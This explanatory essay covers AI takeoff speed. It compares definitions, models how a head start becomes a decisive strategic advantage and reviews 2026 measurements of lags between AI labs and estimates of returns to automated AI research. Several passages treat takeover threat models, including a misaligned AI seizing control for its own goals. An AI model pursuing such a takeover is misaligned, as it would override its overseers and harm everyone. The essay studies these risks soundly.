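# Takeoff speed, early AI takeover and long-run risk

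## What takeoff speed means and why it bears on takeover

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about takeoff speed, with guesses from minutes to centuries, and some writers expect no takeoff at all. Takeoff speed affects whether the first very capable AI system, or whoever controls it, could gain power over everyone else before a competitor has anything comparable.

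People disagree about takeoff speed partly because they mean different things by "slow" and "fast". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an overview, collects about a dozen definitions, two of which have become standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the other in a 2018 essay.

### The basic terms

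Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. By contrast, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, require only that AGI can do most economically valuable work, while the expert surveys they review ask about machines that outperform humans at every task. The definition used here excludes work that needs a body. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, even a very smart AI cannot do plumbing until someone connects it to a robot.

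In his book, Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, and "strong superintelligence" for one that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A company could plausibly have the weaker kind for some time before it has the stronger.

Takeover means that an AI, or people using one, gains lasting control of the world against everyone else's will. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, might attempt this for its own ends. A perfectly obedient AI might also do it for a government, a company or a handful of executives. Either attempt succeeds only if the rest of the world cannot stop it, and takeoff speed affects whether it can.

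### Two ways to measure speed

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between the first machine of roughly human-level intelligence and strong superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He chose them according to what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments can react, and researchers can test systems of gradually increasing power. In a takeoff lasting a few days, hardly anyone outside the project building the AI can respond, so the outcome depends on what happens inside it. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

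Later writers mostly dropped the middle category and moved the boundaries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. The reference entry *AI takeoff* likewise puts a "hard" takeoff at minutes, days or months. From here on, a fast takeoff is one that lasts days to months, and a slow takeoff is one that lasts years to decades.

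Takeoff speed is difficult to measure as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence because both endpoints are hard to date. AI will probably pass humans in some domains long before it does in others, so there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level, and the day it becomes superintelligent is no easier to identify. Two observers of the same events could disagree by years about when takeoff began.

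*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoids both endpoints by defining takeoff speed in terms of world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles always lies inside some four-year interval in which it at least doubles, as long as the economy is not shrinking.

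Even a "slow" takeoff could bring great upheaval. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. To double in four, it must grow by about 19% a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that the worse version will already transform the economy. Slow takeoff in this sense therefore means that AI changes the world a great deal before superintelligence exists. A fast takeoff by the same test would be very unusual historically. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

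Output may also never double within a year, in which case neither label fits. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth will not reach very high levels, perhaps 30% a year, after AI arrives. People who hold that view can still expect superintelligent computers at some point.

### One timeline, slow and fast at once

The two definitions can classify the same events in opposite ways. Suppose a company builds an AGI, keeps it secret, and uses it only for AI research. The system improves for four years until it is a superintelligence, and the company then starts using it in the outside world. During those four years, world output, which the table sets at 100 on the first day, grows at an ordinary 3% a year.

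| Time | Inside the company | World output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first AGI works | 100 |
| After 2 years | The AI is well ahead of the best human researchers | 106 |
| After 4 years | Superintelligence; the company begins to use it outside | 113 |
| After 5 years | The AI designs and runs factories around the world | 225 |

This takeoff took four years, which is slow in the sense adopted above and moderate on Bostrom's scale. It was fast by Christiano's test, because output doubled in the fifth year after growing by only 13% over the previous four. If the secret phase had lasted twenty years, the takeoff would have been slow on Bostrom's scale too, but still fast by Christiano's test.

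The opposite combination is just as easy to imagine. AI systems well short of AGI could spread through the economy and double world output in four years. One laboratory could then complete an AGI that becomes a superintelligence within a few days. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but about as fast as a takeoff can be by Bostrom's durations.

The example also works without secrecy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, with the AI part growing faster. The AI part starts so small that its growth barely shows in the total until it is about to overtake the rest. If it starts at one ten-thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, it is still only about a tenth the size of everything else after three years, but nearly as large a year later.

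Some people expect no warning in the economic statistics. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long predicted a fast takeoff, describes a world in which output grows by about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. In his view, regulation and bureaucracy keep earlier systems from having much effect on output, however clever they are. He accepts that this counts as fast by Christiano's test if an AI converting the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of world output.

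On the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes another measure of takeoff speed. Once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists, she would measure how much physical technology advances each calendar year, expressed in years of progress at the old human pace. In the fast view, as she describes it, AI that has automated AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly improve. It then produces in months, weeks or days what human engineers would have needed centuries to invent. In the slow view, the feedback loop that speeds up AI progress also requires robots, factories and chip plants, so physical changes appear earlier and the whole process takes years.

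The duration of takeoff inside a laboratory helps predict how far its owner can pull ahead, and Christiano's economic test helps predict what position everyone else will be in when that happens. If the world economy has already doubled in four years, governments and rival firms probably have strong AI of their own and have had some time to learn what it can do. In the scenario shown in the table, they have no strong AI and have not had that time.

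### Speed, discontinuity and arrival date

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* follows the researcher Katja Grace in defining a technological discontinuity as an advance that puts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. An AI that went from mediocre to human-level overnight would be a large discontinuity, but the takeoff would still be slow if it then took thirty years of work to reach superintelligence.

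Progress can also be smooth and very quick. Astral Codex Ten's review of Davidson (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson's report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends at 100%. Davidson's central estimate for that period was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year afterwards and no sudden jump.

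A smooth takeoff may even take less time than a sharp one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* explains that if progress is smooth, each generation of AI helps to build the next throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that AI contributed little to AI research until near the end. The post suggests that readers conflated smooth progress with a later arrival of AGI because Christiano, who popularized "slow takeoff", happened to expect both.

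Takeoff speed is also separate from the date AGI arrives, so forecasts of that date don't imply a speed. AGI could arrive next year and take decades to surpass humanity by a wide margin, or arrive in 2060 and do so in a week. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report that the latest large survey of experts had a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, and some heads of leading laboratories expected it within one to four years.

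Cotra thinks much of today's disagreement about AI risk comes from the distinction between when AGI arrives and how quickly it changes the world afterwards. Cotra suspects that many people who are not especially worried now expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. However, people who expect a slow takeoff usually have reason to expect AGI later, because whatever makes AI progress hard after AGI probably makes it hard before AGI too.

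### Decisive strategic advantage and the number of powers

The kind of lead that matters most is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a technological or other advantage large enough to make complete world domination possible. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system might confer a DSA in a world without other advanced AI but not in a world full of it.

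Having such an advantage is different from using it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), participants argued over whether the United States had one in 1945, when only it had atomic bombs and it did not try to conquer the world with them. One thought it possible. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing vast territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group inside the bomb project could easily have done so. Who holds the advantage therefore matters too, because a laboratory that owns the best AI in the world still operates inside a state that has police and an army.

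If an actor uses a DSA, the result is a unipolar world, in which one actor dominates. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In a multipolar world, several powerful actors remain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to lead to this outcome, because commercial developers would license out copies of their AGI and competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives.

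The risk of takeover depends on how widely the gains from AI spread, as well as on how fast they come. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that advanced machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which is faster than anything in Christiano's slow scenario. Yet he expects the gains to spread over many projects, with none able to overpower the rest. These views are consistent because he denies that the leading project can keep its improvements to itself.

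A faster takeoff can lead to takeover by widening the gap in capability that a given head start produces. If the leader's takeoff lasts three months, a follower six months behind still hasn't reached AGI when it ends, whereas in a ten-year takeoff the same follower is only a twentieth of the way behind. The size of the gap affects whether the leader can take over. Cotra gives the example of a six-month lead in AI becoming a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would probably amount to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In the 2014 discussion under Grace's post, Christiano agreed that very rapid changes in capability would produce a DSA, especially if they surprised the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes. Whether anyone takes over then affects how many AGIs there will be and who controls them, since a dominant actor could forbid all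 others, while a world without one would probably contain several AGIs with different owners and goals.

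## How a head start becomes a gap in capability

The same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Suppose capability doubles every six months and the leader is three months ahead. That lead is half a doubling, so the leader's AI is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower's. If progress is ten times as fast, capability doubles about every 18 days. A three-month lead is then five doublings, and the leader's AI is 2^5, or 32, times as capable. For a lead L and a doubling time d in the same units, the ratio is 2^(L/d).

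The larger gap opens because the leader speeds up first. Suppose progress accelerates tenfold, from one doubling every 180 days to one every 18, once a developer's AI can do most of the work of AI research. The leader reaches that point three months early and gains five doublings in those months, while the follower gains half a doubling at the old pace and reaches the same point. The follower then accelerates too, so both progress at the same rate and the ratio between them stays at 32.

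"Times as capable" means something only on a particular scale. One common scale is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. On that scale, a leader 32 times ahead might complete tasks that take an expert a month when the follower can only complete tasks that take a day, but it would not have 32 times the factories or weapons.

The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months. If the lead falls to one month at the faster pace, the leader is only 3.2 times ahead. If it falls to nine days, it has shrunk by the same factor as the doubling time, so the ratio is 1.4, the same as before the acceleration.

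### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead could last long enough to be decisive even without a sudden takeoff. He started from Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then asked how long a lead one country would have needed in the industrial era to conquer the world, and settled on about 30 years.

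Kokotajlo compared armies across time using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939 against the whole world in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships similarly made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the comparison ignores supply, since an army from 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and parts in 1910. The comparison also uses states that already held a sizable share of the world's wealth, so a company would presumably need a longer lead.

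If 30 years was enough then, 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a takeoff of this kind would give a single project or AI a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that one project can lead in capability without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

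Kokotajlo also had to explain why nobody had managed this in the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its industrial techniques at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. He thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that leaks and spying would become only a little more frequent while research sped up 10 to 100 times. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also didn't expect much pressure to sell the technology early. At the time, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money.

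In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and the front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, however, six months comes to 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year bar only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

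Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time, which can shrink even as the lead in ideas grows.

Kokotajlo's revised toy model makes each project's rate of discovery proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas to itself. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals double every year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still exactly one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway on-ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same.

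If only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own researchers and the other 90% are public, the public ideas act like a strong wind behind both cars that supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car still pulls slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The table gives an example in which the follower makes slightly fewer discoveries of its own than the leader.

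| | At the old pace | A year after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Public ideas per year | 90 | 900 |
| Leader's own ideas per year | 10 | 100 |
| Follower's own ideas per year | 9 | 90 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 300 | 310 |
| Leader's lead in time | 3 years | Under 4 months |

The leader would need a lead of nearly 3,000 ideas to be three years ahead at the new pace. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

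However, the lead needed to dominate the world also shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo estimates that it falls from 30 years to 3 when progress becomes ten times faster. The leader in the table has about a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the speedup, so if everyone speeds up together, it remains about as far from dominating the world as it was. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that it might, called his model "a bit janky", and guessed that a better one would work that way. Under either model, faster progress helps the leader only to the extent that its rivals don't speed up as much.

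He still holds in the review that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff and that leads of this length are reasonably common. In the discussion below it, he added that leaks and spying will probably speed up less than AI research does, which would make a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations. He was unsure whether this outweighs the automatic shrinking. He also thought research might be very unevenly distributed. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

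Kokotajlo gives no calculation for the 30%, but his model suggests why the share matters. Suppose two projects start level, ideas arrive at a steady rate for three years, and the follower discovers nothing itself. If the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house, it ends up about four months ahead. If it finds 30% in-house, it ends up about 15 months ahead, but that lead shrinks to about four months if the follower makes two-thirds as many discoveries as the leader. A large share of the world's research therefore helps the leader much less if the follower has a large share too.

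### What closes a lead

AI developers publish some of their ideas and keep others secret, but followers can learn the secret ones when researchers change employers or talk to each other, or can reconstruct them from public information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. And after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies had their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power.

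Even a company that understood a new method the day it appeared would need time to copy it, because it would have to train a model with it. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months. If training runs and job changes stay that slow while the leader speeds up tenfold, the follower remains three months behind. This is the case that produced the 32-fold gap. Faster research would shrink the lead much more if it also sped up copying.

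Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, and about 4 billion are enough to distill a capable reasoning model. The essay's rough estimate is that distillation lets a company use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Small models gain much less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while a version distilled into a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up with the models its rivals have released, and the follower has to find something new to overtake those rivals.

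Theft is the most abrupt way to close a lead. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, immediately has the same model as the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot currently prevent this. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level withstands a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies could reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model and researchers able to improve it, while the leader would already have both and would keep improving the same model.

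### What lengthens a lead

Companies can copy each other's ideas, but two companies cannot use the same chip at once. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with few chips also tests fewer ideas, including the ones it copies. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency and imitation probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

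Rich companies can also hire away good researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But the American advantage in talent may be weakening. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 (reported in The Next Web, 2026).

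A leader can also keep its best model internal and use it for research while denying rivals access to its outputs. Companies already hold models back for months. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The analysis estimates that Anthropic released its Fable model about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

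A company that holds a model back loses sales. Kokotajlo lists this among the factors that shorten a lead, because rivals that do sell can spend the revenue on catching up. A company can sell access to a model without revealing how it works, but customers can then distill it by training their own models on its outputs.

Even once AI does the research, a follower that improves in the same way as the leader stays the same number of months behind, however large the gap in capability becomes, as Kokotajlo's two cars show. For the lead in time to grow, the leader must have something the follower lacks, such as more chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that leaves this out. Its adherents expect any gap to grow ever faster once AI does the research, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The paper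 quotes an Anthropic investor presentation predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Still, a fixed lead of a few months could be enough if the leader uses its advantage before the follower reaches the same capability.

It is unclear how large a capability gap an AI would need to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On that view, a three-month lead is decisive only if AI advances many levels in that time.

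### The gaps measured in 2026

Published measurements usually give the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Clock-time lead is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present position. The two agree if the follower advances as fast as the leader did, but a chip shortage could make the true lead longer than the measured one by slowing the follower. Companies also release models in discrete steps, so the measured lead depends on whether one compares the follower with the leader's next model up, the next one down, or a trend line, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

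The best released models from the leading American AI companies were very close in capability in spring 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top ECI score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and back to OpenAI. By late April, OpenAI's best released model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide. Anthropic's and Meta's April models roughly matched the top score from two months earlier. These scores exclude unreleased models, so a company could have had a larger lead in private.

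China is further behind. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones measures much the same gap.

For that comparison Epoch AI takes the best open model available on each day and finds the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds narrower tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of one and the difficulty of the other together. CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro across cybersecurity, software engineering,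 science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | Follower and leader | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Five fields (CAISI) | 8 months |
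| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and closed models | Hacking skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models | Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI fixed in advance, some of which are not public. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize harder for the public ones. The gap may also be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on narrow hacking tasks AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to a closed model released 4.3 months earlier, and that the gap was somewhat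 longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, concerned the same problem. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

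Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the American models did in about 20. The tests were few, but the results make it hard to believe that the gap had closed in the area Amodei was discussing.

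News reports often express the gap between the United States and China as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the gap more than tripled between April and May. A few percentage points can represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on the test.

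Researchers also disagree about whether followers are catching up over time. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model fell by about half with each new era. In the latest era, two open models passed the closed models they were compared with after 4.8 and 6 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models instead rose slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

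A shorter lag in months need not mean a smaller gap in capability if frontier models are improving faster. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI, two later models beat both trends.

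With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the leader can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its followers can. At that pace, the lag in 2025 meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, but only 1.7 to 2.4 times if capability was then doubling every eight months. The gap in capability may therefore not have narrowed, even though the lag in months has. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, "but the months are denser now".

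The lag of Chinese models may grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave them up to nine months behind. With capability doubling every 4.7 months, a nine-month lag would mean about a 3.8-fold gap in capability. At that pace, a developer would need a lead of almost two years to be 32 times as capable as its rival.

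## Whether AI research by AI would make takeoff fast

A three-month lead becomes a 32-fold gap in capability only if something makes AI progress about ten times faster. The usual candidate is AI that does AI research. Its research improves AI, and the same chips can then run more and better AI researchers, who improve AI further.

Hardware is the slow part of this loop because better chips take years to manufacture and install. Software improves faster because a laboratory can use an improvement almost at once. It includes the algorithms, data and code behind an AI model and the methods for using the finished model. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates as AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Companies would keep buying chips, so calculations that assume a fixed stock leave out one source of progress.

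The loop would start with a very large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the average of 500,000 tokens that models have used on research tasks of up to eight hours. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

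The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. The first ones may need far more. An AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the software became more efficient.

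### Explosion or fizzle

A huge workforce makes progress fast at first, but progress may not keep accelerating. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Forethought's Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can then run two AGIs. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

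| | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AGIs writing them | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is below 1, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

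In the explosion column, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that any number of them would fit into eight months. Real progress can't become infinite. No program will make a pocket calculator think like a human expert, and as software approaches its limits, r has to fall below 1, which would end any explosion.

Progress that eventually fizzles out can also be fast at first. If software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after that first month take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

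### From r to a speed

Economists who study innovation express the same idea in an equation:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and when λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

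Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Suppose that software initially doubles every six months, a growth rate of g = 1.39 a year, and that λ = 1. With A set to 1 at the start, the growth rate is g × A^k, where k = 1 − 1/r. Progress is ten times as fast once A^k reaches 10, which takes 0.9/(kg) years.

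| r | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 130-fold |

When r is close to 1, small differences in it greatly affect how quickly progress accelerates. At 1.2, software has to become a million times better before progress is ten times as fast, and it may reach its limits before then. At 1.5, the first tenfold acceleration takes almost two years, so an explosion of this kind would look unremarkable for much of its duration. If r held steady, another tenfold acceleration would follow within about ten weeks.

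### The estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r with AI doing all the research, so researchers estimate it from years when humans did the research. They compare how fast AI software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Ho and Whitfill did this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and intervals that extend well below 1 for the other two.

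Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that, if r stays that high and nothing else slows progress, AI will progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation. The formula above gives 2.3 years for their average r of 1.39.

Their figure is lower partly because they start with software doubling every 4.5 months instead of every six, which alone cuts the wait to 1.7 years. They also set λ at 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That cuts the wait further, to 15 months. Their figure is 17 months because they assume the whole first doubling takes 4.5 months, although progress is already accelerating during it.

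A λ above 1 is hard to believe, since researchers working in parallel usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call it unrealistic and attribute it to poor data, though they hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, all the times in the table above would be two-thirds longer. The claim that progress would accelerate is therefore better supported than the claim that it would become ten times as fast within a year and a half.

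The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Laboratories were also acquiring far more computing power over the same years, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. But the estimates mostly ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

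The estimate of r also depends on how research effort is measured. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers instead of papers, the growth rates of those inputs implied an r of about 0.96. That measure leaves out academic research, which has grown more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

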